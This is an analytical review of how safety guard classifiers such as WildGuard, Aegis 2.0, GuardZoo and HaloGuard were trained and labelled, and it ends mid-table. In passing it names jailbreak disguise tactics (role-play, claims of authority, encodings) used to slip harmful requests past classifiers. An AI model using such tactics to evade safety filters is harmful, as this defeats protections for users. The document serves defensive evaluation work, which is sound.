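To create the harmful prompts, the team started with 13 kinds of harm, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses, and listed narrower topics within each by hand, such as body shaming under stereotypes. GPT-4 received one topic at a time, with a definition of its category, and wrote three realistic requests that a model should refuse. Software then removed prompts whose wording overlapped too much.

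GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that a classifier might wrongly flag. Some only sound dangerous, like a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby-Dick*. Others deal with sensitive subjects.

The team made adversarial prompts using tactics from real users. They used OpenAI's moderation service to pick out potentially harmful messages from two public collections of chat logs, and GPT-4 to separate what each user wanted from the tactic used to disguise it. They then drew two to seven tactics at random and applied them to a vanilla prompt. They disguised both harmless and harmful prompts, which gave 20,089 harmless and 20,267 harmful adversarial items. A classifier that treated every disguise as a sign of harm would therefore be wrong on about half of these items.

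Real users therefore influenced nearly half of the training set, even though their own messages make up only 2% of it.

For 17,821 of the synthetic prompts, the team collected one response that complied and one that refused. They sent each prompt to a group of eight models with an added sentence telling the model to comply or refuse. The sentence was necessary because models often refused harmless requests that looked risky. Since both kinds of response follow the same prompt, the guard has to use the response to distinguish them.

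Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on an early version of the data and found that it mislabelled several kinds of response, mostly ones that helped the user but included a warning or caveat. They then had GPT-4 write more responses of those kinds, which became the 3,501 complex items.

### Checking the machine labels

A model told to refuse may comply, or vice versa. The team therefore used GPT-4 to label the open models' exchanges for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and recategorised items that didn't match the original instruction. This addresses the problem Markov and colleagues had when they took labels directly from the generating prompt.

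To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority vote on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

The 82% agreement on responses doesn't show how many harmful responses GPT-4 recognised. Only about 17% of responses were harmful in WildGuardTest, which came from the same generation process. If the audited sample had the same share, labelling every response harmless would have matched the annotators 83% of the time. The share may have been higher, since the design aimed for harmful compliances in about 30% of the pairs. At that share, the same approach would have matched them 70% of the time. The 92% agreement on prompts is stronger evidence, because nearly half of the test prompts were harmful and giving every prompt the same label would match the annotators only a little over 50% of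 the time.

People also found response harm the hardest of the three to judge, with a kappa of 0.50 on WildGuardTest. Some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators may therefore come from borderline items that people disagree on too.

After people labelled the test set, the team ran GPT-4 on it and reread the items where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority label. This can catch careless human labels, but not mistakes that the annotators and GPT-4 share. Any correction moves a label towards GPT-4's answer, and WildGuard was trained mainly on GPT-4's labels, so the check may favour WildGuard slightly.

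### What happened when each part was removed

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, leaving out a different part of the training set each time. The table gives F1 in per cent for prompt classification. They didn't repeat any of the runs, so they couldn't directly measure how much the scores vary by chance. They also trained six different base models on the full set, and the last row gives the range of those scores as a rough guide to that variation.

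| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildGuardTest, vanilla | WildGuardTest, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| Without synthetic adversarial | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 | 84.4 |
| Without synthetic vanilla | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
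| Without real chats | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Without annotator-written | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Full set, six base models | 70.8–73.8 | 71.5–73.8 | 87.2–90.3 | 94.7–99.8 | 84.2–85.5 | 91.3–92.9 | 88.2–89.5 |

Removing the synthetic adversarial data lowered F1 on adversarial prompts from 85.5 to 77.1, a much larger change than any switch of base model caused. Removing the real chats, only 1,888 items, lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. Removing the annotator-written prompts had its largest effect on Aegis, the test set of Nvidia's first Aegis dataset, where F1 fell by 10 points.

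The table shows that each of the four parts clearly helps on at least one benchmark, but removing a part often leaves the other scores unchanged or improves them. This supports a weaker claim than Rao and colleagues' conclusion that all four are essential for high performance across tasks. Without the synthetic vanilla data, F1 on the whole of WildGuardTest rose from 88.9 to 89.8, which is roughly 16 fewer mistakes on 1,756 prompts. Different base models differ by more than that, so the rise isn't good evidence that the data did harm. But it does show that the guard didn't need those roughly 31,500 synthetic items on this test.

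More surprisingly, the score on vanilla prompts rose from 91.7 to 93.4. A likely reason is that the team had made the adversarial prompts by disguising generated vanilla ones, so the remaining data still covered many of the same subjects.

HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, shows what the synthetic vanilla data did contribute. F1 there fell from 98.9 to 79.3 without it, and the real loss is larger than those figures suggest. All 239 HarmBench prompts in this test are harmful, so the guard can't raise a false alarm and precision is always 1. With recall r, the score is then

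F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

The full version's F1 of 98.9 corresponds to a recall of about 98%, or 5 missed prompts out of 239. The version without synthetic vanilla data had an F1 of 79.3, which corresponds to a recall of about 66%, or 82 missed prompts. One possible cause is the loss of training examples about copyright violations. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce protected work, and the synthetic vanilla data has 1,507 items on this subject, while the adversarial data has 264. Rao and colleagues don't break the missed prompts down by subject, so this is a guess.

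The synthetic vanilla data also helped the guard recognise refusals. Without it, F1 for refusal on WildGuardTest fell from 88.6 to 84.9, below the scores of all six base models.

### Why a drop in score is hard to interpret

Removing a part also makes the training set smaller. WildGuardTrain without the synthetic adversarial data has about 46,400 items, little more than half the original number. Rao and colleagues trained every version for two passes over its data, in batches of 128, so the number of model updates fell from about 1,360 to about 725. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from less training rather than from the loss of the synthetic adversarial data. Retraining on a random half of the full set would have shown how much, but they report no such run.

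Size can't explain the result for the real chats, because removing them shrinks the set by only 2%. It can't explain the improvements either.

Gains from removing one part of a training set may come from the changed proportions of the remaining data. Removing the synthetic vanilla items raises the share of real chats from 2.2% to about 3.5%, and F1 on ToxicChat rises from 70.8 to 75.3. Because removing one part also gives the others more weight, an ablation can't separate the two effects.

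A larger problem is that parts of the training set resemble particular tests. ToxicChat contains messages to a demonstration of the Vicuna model hosted by the research group LMSYS, and one of the two chat logs used for the real-chat items comes from the same group. The Aegis test takes its prompts from an Anthropic dataset that also supplied most of the annotator-written items. WildGuardTest is a held-out portion of the synthetic data. Among the prompt tests, the guard's score fell most on ToxicChat when the real chats were removed and most on Aegis when the annotator-written prompts were removed. The two large synthetic parts don't follow this pattern, since removing either one lowered the score most on HarmBench.

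WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts use tactics from the same pool as the training prompts, so the 8.4-point drop on them shows that examples of those tactics help a guard recognise them, but not that the examples help against tactics outside the pool. HarmBench also has a set of model responses, mostly to adversarial prompts generated by various automatic methods. Removing the synthetic adversarial data lowered F1 for classifying those responses only from 86.3 to 85.8.

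The comparison with other guards has the same weakness. WildGuard scored 11 points higher on adversarial prompts than the best open alternative, but the alternatives had never trained on this pool of tactics.

### Prompts that helped the guard judge responses

The most unexpected result is that removing the annotator-written items, which contain no responses, lowered the average F1 on four public tests of response classification from 82.4 to 76.4. The six base models ranged from 78.8 to 82.4 on the same average, so the drop looks real. The score fell from 84.4 to 79.6 on BeaverTails, whose prompts come partly from the Anthropic collection that supplied many of the removed items. It fell further, from 94.7 to 81.8, on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch over-cautious models.

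A guard trained only to classify responses also averaged 76.4. It couldn't use the 48,783 prompts without responses either. Training on prompt classification may therefore also help a guard classify responses, perhaps because the harm in a response often depends on what the user asked for.

Training on the other two tasks as well doesn't clearly improve prompt classification. Rao and colleagues say that training on all three tasks together beat training on each one separately, except for refusals on XSTest. In their summary table, the prompt-only guard averages 86.0 on the public prompt benchmarks and the full WildGuard averages 86.1. But the prompt-only guard's five individual scores, listed in the appendix, average 87.0. The summary table also lists an average of 84.8 for the version without annotator-written data, but its individual scores average 83.6. The table above uses the individual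 scores.

### How Aegis 2.0 was put together

People did more of the labelling for Aegis 2.0. Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from four existing collections, which include harmful questions that people wrote to test models, jailbreaks that circulated online and prompts from AI-assisted red-teaming. Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model with little safety training, wrote the responses. It complied with many harmful requests, so the dataset had many harmful responses but few refusals. To add more refusals, the team had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 of them, using strategies such as declining outright, explaining the possible consequences or steering the conversation to a safer subject. They labelled all of these responses safe without having anyone check them individually.

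The finished dataset has 34,248 items. People labelled 29,048 of them, all except the added refusals. Each labelled item was supposed to get at least three labels, but the reported total of 86,736 labels averages slightly under three per item.

The annotators also helped write the taxonomy. It began with 12 core categories of harm, and annotators could choose "Other" and describe any harm that fitted none of them. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorised advice. Generating data from a fixed list of categories, as was done with GPT-4 for WildGuardMix, offers no comparable way to find missing categories.

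Annotators could also mark an item "Needs Caution" when it was ambiguous or lacked context. This was the majority label for 3,840 items, about 13% of the human-labelled items. A developer has to convert it to "safe" or "unsafe" before training an ordinary guard. Ghosh and colleagues chose "safe" for all their experiments, which makes about 52% of the human-labelled items unsafe. Choosing "unsafe" would raise that share to 65%.

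Nvidia released two guards with the first Aegis dataset, one that treats the label "Needs Caution" as harmful and a more permissive one that treats it as harmless. Rao and colleagues tested both as filters for a chat model that complied with 79.8% of a set of jailbreaks when unfiltered. With the stricter guard, the system complied with 12.4% of the jailbreaks and refused 16.0% of harmless adversarial prompts. With the permissive guard, it complied with 32.7% and refused 3.6%. Much of the apparent difference in quality between two guards can therefore come from one decision about how to treat ambiguous labels.

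### Why a label for the whole conversation fails on refusals

Human annotators labelled each Aegis 2.0 conversation as a whole, because labelling the prompt and the response separately would have been more cumbersome. A refusal to explain how to send a bomb by post could therefore be labelled "unsafe" just because the question was unsafe.

Ghosh and colleagues gave each prompt the label of its conversation. They labeled responses in safe conversations "safe" and used a jury of three LLMs (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) only to label responses in unsafe conversations.

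This repairs the responses but not the prompts. When a harmless question receives a harmful answer, the whole conversation is labelled unsafe, and so is the question. Ghosh and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a prompt which draws out a harmful response should itself count as unsafe. That makes sense for a disguised attack but not for an innocent question that a poorly trained model answered badly. *GLiGuard* found prompts such as "Are you doing well today?" labelled unsafe in Aegis 2.0 and attributes these labels to longer dialogues that were unsafe as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues' rule could produce the same kind of error.

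Machines, including the jury, supplied many of the response labels in a dataset that Ghosh and colleagues list as human-labelled. If conversations with responses were unsafe as often as the human-labelled items overall, the jury labelled about 6,300 responses. Adding the 5,200 generated refusals would bring the machine-made share to about two-thirds of all response labels.

### Removing the jury, the categories and the refusals

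To measure what each step contributed, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on several versions of the data. Their main ablation is cumulative, so each row leaves out everything the rows above it left out, plus something more. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over three training runs, and includes Llama 3.1's score before fine-tuning.

| Version | OpenAI moderation, prompts | WildGuardTest, prompts | WildGuardTest, responses | XSTest, responses | Average |
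|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning | 70.6 | 80.6 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| All three components | 77.0 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| Without generated refusals | 75.9 | 83.3 | 77.1 | 84.7 | 80.3 |
| Also without the nine extra categories | 78.9 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| Also without jury labels | 79.3 | 78.7 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

Dropping the jury labels cut F1 on WildGuardTest responses from 75.3 to 51.1. The appendix describes the version without jury labels as still using the extra categories. If so, the fair comparison is with 77.1, but the loss is about as large. The guard was also worse at judging responses than Llama 3.1 had been before fine-tuning, because the wrong labels introduced errors that the original model did not make.

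Ghosh and colleagues call the result random-chance performance, but a simpler rule fits the number better. A classifier that flagged responses at random half the time would have an F1 of about 25 on this test. Now consider one that ignores the response and flags it whenever the prompt is harmful. WildGuardTest has 810 harmful prompts and 299 harmful responses. If all the harmful responses follow harmful prompts, this classifier finds all 299 and makes 511 false alarms:

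F1 = 2 × 299 / (2 × 299 + 511) ≈ 0.54

The guard's actual score was 0.511, and it didn't recognise harmful prompts perfectly. It seems to have learned from the conversation labels that any response to a harmful prompt is harmful.

The other steps had smaller effects. Adding the generated refusals raised F1 on XSTest responses from 84.7 to 88.3 but lowered it on WildGuardTest responses from 77.1 to 75.7. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, the guard did about as well or slightly better without the refusals.

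The effect of the nine extra categories depends on what else is in the mixture. Including them changes the category list in the guard's instructions and the category names it learns to produce, but not the safe and unsafe labels. In the nested ablation, they raised the average score by 1.6 points because Ghosh and colleagues had already removed the refusals. With the refusals in place, the guard trained with only the core categories averaged 81.3, and the one trained with the extra categories averaged 80.8. If the team had removed the extra categories first, those categories would have looked slightly harmful.

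### Why WildGuardTest doesn't test the jury independently

To choose their jury, Ghosh and colleagues tested four models and eight phrasings of the instructions on 2,000 random items and kept the combination whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard's licence restrictions led them to build a substitute rather than use its labels directly.

WildGuard was itself trained mainly on GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 indirectly influenced the choice of jury that labelled the responses used to train Nvidia's guard. WildGuardTest comes from the same project as WildGuard, and GPT-4 helped to check its labels. A guard trained on labels from a jury selected for agreeing with WildGuard should therefore do well on WildGuardTest.

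The team also trained a version on WildGuard's own response labels. It scored 75.8 on WildGuardTest responses, almost the same as the 75.7 scored by the version trained on the jury's labels. On XSTest responses it scored 92.6 against 88.3, but Rao and colleagues collected the XSTest labels as well as WildGuard's. The finding that conversation labels fail on refusals still holds, because the loss is too large and has a clear cause. But these results don't show how often the jury would agree with people who read the responses under Aegis 2.0's own guidelines. Ghosh and colleagues report no human audit of the jury's labels comparable to Rao and colleagues' check on 500 items.

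Each guard also scored higher on its own project's test. WildGuard scored 88.9 on WildGuardTest prompts, compared with 82.1 for Nvidia's guard. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, Nvidia's guard scored 86.8 and WildGuard scored 81.9.

### Adding data about staying on topic

Ghosh and colleagues also added a topic-following dataset, which has little to do with safety. It contains 1,080 dialogues in nine fields, in which a chatbot receives detailed instructions for one job and users sometimes stray from it. If a customer closing a bank account asks about trends in digital payments, the bot should steer the conversation back to the account. The task resembles prompt classification because the model must compare a message with written rules and decide whether to engage.

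The team expected this to help a guard apply categories that were not in its training taxonomy. They tested four such categories, and the table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

| New category | Safety data only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Legal advice | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| Medical advice | 89.5 | 94.1 |
| Requests for explicit images | 69.9 | 77.2 |

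All four scores improved, but the categories weren't entirely new. Unauthorised advice is one of the nine categories that came from the annotators' comments, and it overlaps with financial, legal and medical advice. The largest gain was on explicit images, although the taxonomy already covered sexual content in general. The team generated the test prompts synthetically, so the results may not hold for real users' questions.

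The guard trained without topic-following data learned from a bare list of category names, while the one trained with it apparently learned from full descriptions of what each category allows and forbids. The new categories came with full descriptions too, so practice in reading such descriptions could account for some of the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a guard on full descriptions but no topic-following data. They report its scores only on the standard benchmarks, where it averaged 81.2, against 81.6 with topic-following data. The added data raised the score on OpenAI's prompts from 78.6 to 81.0 and lowered it on WildGuardTest prompts from 84.3 to 81.6.

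### How the origin of labels gets lost

Later developers often reuse these datasets without explaining how they were labeled. *GLiGuard* trains a guard with 0.3 billion parameters on WildGuardTrain's unchanged labels and mistakenly calls them human-annotated.

GPT-4 labelled even the prompts that people had written. About 3,100 of those prompts came from the training set of the first Aegis dataset, which already had human labels. People did label WildGuardTest and the audit sample of 500, which may have caused the confusion about who labelled the training data.

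The mistake matters because *GLiGuard* adds another layer of machine labels. For each prompt or response marked unsafe, GPT-4.1 received the text and that verdict, then chose one of 14 categories of harm. For unsafe prompts, it also chose one of 11 jailbreak strategies. Everything marked safe was automatically labeled "benign". If GPT-4 had wrongly marked a harmless prompt as unsafe, GPT-4.1 would still have been asked which harm it involved, and the error would appear in two labels that seem to confirm each other. The paper warns that the new labels are only weakly supervised, meaning nobody verified them individually, but gives no such warning about the original safe or unsafe verdicts.

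The added labels also affect the guard's decisions. By default, the guard flags an item if either the safety classifier labels it unsafe or the category classifier detects any harm. This raised average F1 on five prompt benchmarks to 87.7, from 87.0 with the safety classifier alone. The gain came from SimpleSafetyTests (+4.3) and HarmBench (+3.2), which contain only harmful prompts, so adding flags can't lower F1 on them. On the three benchmarks that also include harmless prompts, F1 changed by +0.1, −0.5 and −4.0.

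## Audits of the labels

Guard models are trained and evaluated on labeled data, and some of the labels are wrong. Researchers mainly check labels by having several people label the same item, having an expert decide the correct label, or relabeling the data with a stronger model. These methods measure different things. A label is only right or wrong under a particular policy, so the results of every audit also depend on which policy the checkers apply.

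### What each kind of check can establish

Repeat labelling measures how consistently people apply a policy. For BeaverTails, the set of questions and answers that Wen and colleagues used to train ThinkGuard, the developers report that annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. Suppose this is the share of annotator pairs who agreed, that every item has a correct label, and that each annotator misses it independently with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

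(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8168

and e is about 0.10. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong on about 3% of items. The real figure is probably higher, because people tend to stumble on the same hard items. Repeat labelling also can't find an error that everyone makes. If all the annotators misread an instruction in the same way, they agree perfectly.

An expert can tie a label to a particular policy but has to judge the case independently. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model argues against a response, another defends it, and a third gives a verdict, all using passages from a written policy. A legal expert reviewed 33 of the system's decisions on privacy and copyright and agreed with 31. The expert was reviewing the system's reasoning and verdicts, though, so the result shows how often a lawyer found them acceptable.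 A lawyer who judged the cases without seeing the system's output might have agreed less often.

A stronger model can relabel a whole dataset at low cost. Comparing its labels with the original ones shows where they differ, but someone still has to check which label is correct.

A weaker check tests only whether a label and its explanation match. For GuardSet, the dataset for their advisory guard, Huang and colleagues converted the labels of more than 55 public datasets to "harmful" or "harmless" and had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each. GPT-4o-mini then discarded items whose label and explanation didn't match, and people checked samples. A wrong label with a plausible explanation would pass the automatic check, and language models are good at writing one for whatever label they receive.

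### Mistakes, unclear policies and differences of judgement

Annotators disagree for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three:

- An annotator misunderstands the task or makes a slip. Better training and checking should help.
- The policy is unclear. A rule against offensive language may not say whether a history lesson can quote it, and the developer has to rewrite the rule.
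- Annotators understand the rule and still judge the case differently, because they hold different views about harm. The developer then has to decide whose judgement the guard should follow.

When annotators disagree, a majority vote removes occasional slips, but it also settles unclear rules by accident and discards the minority's view.

To find out why people chose their labels, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation has ratings from 123 people and a label from safety experts. Many of the users' messages were deliberately provocative, but the raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's response.

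The team first listed things a conversation might contain, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. A language model marked which of these appeared in each conversation. For each rater, the team then fitted a small set of rules that predicted the rater's labels, for example "unsafe if the conversation contains both A and B". They fitted the same kind of rules to the experts' labels and looked for rules that appeared in a rater's set but not in the experts' set.

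Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the chatbot responded safely. They misunderstood the task, and their error resembles the problem that whole-conversation labels caused in Aegis 2.0. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, though the experts had labelled these responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject is enough.

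Raters from different demographic groups sometimes disagreed about what was unsafe. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call the chatbot's reply unsafe. In another, raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while raters with less education did not.

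Researchers have to read the rules and decide which of these three causes lie behind them, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that an unclear policy often hides a disagreement about values. Some of the differences between groups could also be due to chance, because there are only 350 conversations and many possible comparisons. The team does not claim that a person's age or education causes their judgement.

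One proposal is to add the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the rules learned from the majority. By design, a rule can only label a conversation unsafe, so every added rule makes the combined classifier stricter. This protects people who see harm that the majority misses, but it doesn't help people who think the majority flags too much.

### How often models disagree with each other

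Oesterling and colleagues also measured disagreement between language models. Five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, labelled responses from the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items.

Nobody decided which model was right, but the figures still imply a minimum number of errors. When two models give opposite labels to an item that has one correct label, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of items, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It may be higher, because items that both models mislabel don't appear as disagreements.

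The team also estimates that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They apply the 10% to 20% range to the whole dataset and argue that people disagree more than models do. The estimate is loose because the range comes from one category of harm, and BeaverTails supplies no detailed guidelines that the models could have followed. A label that combines several votes should also change less often than a single annotator's.

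The rules fitted to each model's labels also describe those labels only partially. They matched the five models' labels on 71% to 83% of BeaverTails items and 74% to 80% of WildGuardMix items. In an easier test, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules clearly showed the difference.

Some developers keep disagreement in the labels instead of resolving it by vote. Qwen3Guard (2025), a family of guards from Alibaba, has a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe. A developer can fill such a class by labelling every item with both a strict and a lenient classifier and selecting the items on which they disagree. This identifies borderline items without human review, but it mixes items the policy doesn't clearly cover with items a classifier got wrong. Whoever runs the guard must still decide whether to block controversial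 messages, much as Nvidia had to decide how to treat the "Needs Caution" label in the Aegis data.

### When a stronger model changes the labels

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, relabelled a large collection for a commercial guard that handles text, images and audio. They combined public datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, with private company data, and converted all the labels to "Passed" or "Failed" for toxicity, sexism, privacy or prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the input). After reading samples, they concluded that many of the original labels were based on keywords without regard to context.

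They then gave every item to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote out its reasoning, an explanation and a proposed label. The proposed label differed from the original on 20.9% of 48,218 text items and 20.3% of 17,004 image items.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to Failed | 341 | 1,353 |
| Failed to Passed | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| Total changed | 10,079 | 3,457 |

Nearly all the changes to the text labels were from "Failed" to "Passed". The finished text data has 21,110 "Failed" labels, so the original data must have had about 30,500. Gemini reversed almost a third of those, but only about 2% of the "Passed" labels.

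Avinash and colleagues call this a correction of false positives in the original data. They may be right, since a keyword search would produce this kind of error. But Gemini judged which labels were correct, and the three authors checked only samples of its proposals. They don't report how many proposals they read or rejected, so a reader can't tell how many of the 10,079 changes were improvements and how many replaced the original annotators' policy with Gemini's.

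The image figures also conflict with the stated procedure. The team says it kept every image originally labelled "Failed", yet the table lists 2,104 images that changed from "Failed" to "Passed". The table may count the changes Gemini proposed rather than those the team accepted.

The totals of 48,218 and 17,004 equal the training and test sets combined, so Gemini seems to have relabelled the test items too. If so, the test favours a guard trained on Gemini's labels, as GPT-4's check of WildGuardTest may have favoured WildGuard.

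Another problem is that the labels in the audio data cannot reflect tone. Avinash and colleagues made the audio by having a speech model read the text items in various accents and moods, and they kept the label of the text. An item therefore has the same label whether it is read angrily or calmly. This matters because they argue that a guard should listen to speech directly to capture the tone and emotion that a transcript loses.

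Some audits find too many harmful labels, but Suleymanov and colleagues found possible errors in the other direction. They used CourtGuard to check existing benchmarks and found responses labelled safe that it classified as harmful. In one, a chatbot explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In another, a chatbot said it was happy to write a fake news article to cause panic. Both examples are persuasive, but Suleymanov and colleagues don't count how many labels were wrong, so their audit doesn't show how common such errors are.

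The CourtGuard experiments show how much a measured error can depend on the policy. Using only the safety policy from the industry group MLCommons, CourtGuard matched 84.0% of the labels in a jailbreak dataset. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised agreement to 88.7%, with the same model and labels. Some of the earlier "errors" were cases where the first policy didn't match the annotators' judgment.

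### Sending only the disputes to people

A developer can save human effort by using people only where models disagree. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the GuardZoo dataset this way in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*.

1. The team collected 32,460 items from nine existing datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and merged their categories into 15.
2. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each labelled every item as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe item, they also listed the categories it violated.
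3. If all three models gave the same verdict and the same categories, the team accepted the label. This settled 20,133 items, or 62%.
4. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, using written definitions and examples.

The human annotation was fairly careful. A data company supplied 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who had to pass an exam. The authors reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations, and auditors then checked samples of new work every day.

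Mo and colleagues report no human check of the 20,133 labels that the models agreed on. They call the whole dataset human-annotated, although people decided only 38% of the labels.

The procedure works well if the models make different mistakes. If each model gets the safety verdict wrong on 10% of items and the errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1% of items (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or about 32 in GuardZoo. But the models train on much of the same text and receive similar safety training, so some of their errors probably coincide. If all three wrongly labeled the same 5% of items safe, about 1,600 wrong labels would enter the dataset without human review.

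The rule for accepting labels makes unreviewed errors more likely for harm that the models overlook. An unsafe item goes to a person if the three models recognise the harm but list different categories, whereas it goes straight into the dataset if all three label it safe. Reviewers may therefore spend much of their time choosing between categories of harm and never see harm that all three models missed. OpenAI's active learning had a similar gap, because it rarely chose items that the classifier confidently scored as safe.

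The obvious repair is to give people a random sample of the unanimous labels as well. The sample doesn't have to be large, but a clean result from a small sample proves less than it seems to. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

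If an audit of 128 items finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, p, is about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick approximation. An error rate of 2.3% would mean about 466 wrong labels among GuardZoo's unanimous labels. To bring the limit below 1%, auditors would have to check 299 items and find no errors, which is little work compared with the 12,327 items the team has already labelled.

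This calculation assumes that the auditors are right and that they choose items at random from the whole set. It gives little information about rare categories. Only 70 GuardZoo items have child abuse as their single category, so a random sample of 128 would usually contain none of them. A developer who cares about such a category needs a separate sample from it.

### How wrong labels change a score

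Errors in a test set lower the score of a good classifier, even if they are random. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of items and a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the classifier's own mistakes. The two match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier is truly 95% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. A perfect classifier would score 90%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, so a real difference of five points shrinks to four. Random label errors make good guards look worse and more alike, but they change the ranking only by chance.

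Systematic label errors can change how guards rank. A guard that reproduces every mistake in the labels would score 100% on this test while being right on only 90% of items, and it would beat a guard that makes no mistakes. This can happen whenever the same model labels both the training and the test data.

If annotators wrongly mark harmless prompts as harmful, each one that the guard correctly lets through counts as a miss. If one in ten "harmful" labels is wrong, a perfect guard would appear to miss 10% of harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that most of its guard's apparent misses are of this kind.

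### How HaloGuard's developers made their training data

HaloGuard has 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Its developers, at Astroware AI, turned their constitution into training data in six steps.

1. They wrote 29 policies on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary harmless ones. Within each harmful policy, every narrow subcategory lists the words that it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests that a classifier could most easily confuse with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and the requests include questions about fire investigation.
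2. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, imitating the style of existing collections. Each counterpart has a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism or law enforcement.
3. The developers disguised prompts from both sides with role-play, claims of authority, encodings and unusual formatting. As in WildGuardMix, a disguise alone then says nothing about the label.
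4. Models translated the plain prompts and their counterparts, which brought the data to 46 languages.
5. Another model checked records against the constitution and rewrote those that had drifted, and software removed refusals and broken text.
6. All versions of a prompt, including its counterpart and translations, went into the same part of the data. The test set therefore contains no near-copies of training prompts.

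The developers give no error rate for the finished labels.

A model used as an auditor can fail in a language it handles poorly. In one of their pilots, a second model compared each translated harmful prompt with the English original and was meant to reject translations that softened the request. It rejected 29 out of 30 in Amharic, but manual review and a separate refusal detector found those translations accurate. The high rejection rate came from the auditor's weakness in Amharic, and relying on it would have removed nearly all of the harmful Amharic examples. The developers switched the check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

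The developers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 1,227,290 prompts and compared them with other open guards on seven benchmarks. The table gives F1 in per cent. PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest average among the other guards.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
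| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 80.7 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

These are strong results for such small models, but their synthetic training data was modeled partly on the benchmarks. The generator imitated the style of prompts that came partly from WildGuardMix, both Aegis datasets and ToxicChat, which are four of the seven benchmarks. The developers say they used only the training portions of these datasets.

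The paper also reports two sets of error rates for the 4B model. In one table, the model wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless prompts and misses 7.7% of harmful ones. In another, the figures are 3.5% and 9.6%. The smaller model's rates are 4.3% and 9.5% in both tables. The 4B model therefore catches more harmful prompts than the smaller one in the first table and raises fewer false alarms in the second. The text makes both claims in different places.

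### Judging the benchmarks by HaloGuard's own rules

The developers then reviewed 1,420 items on which HaloGuard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label in two rounds of English testing. They compared each item with the constitution and sorted it into one of three groups.

| Verdict | Items | Share |
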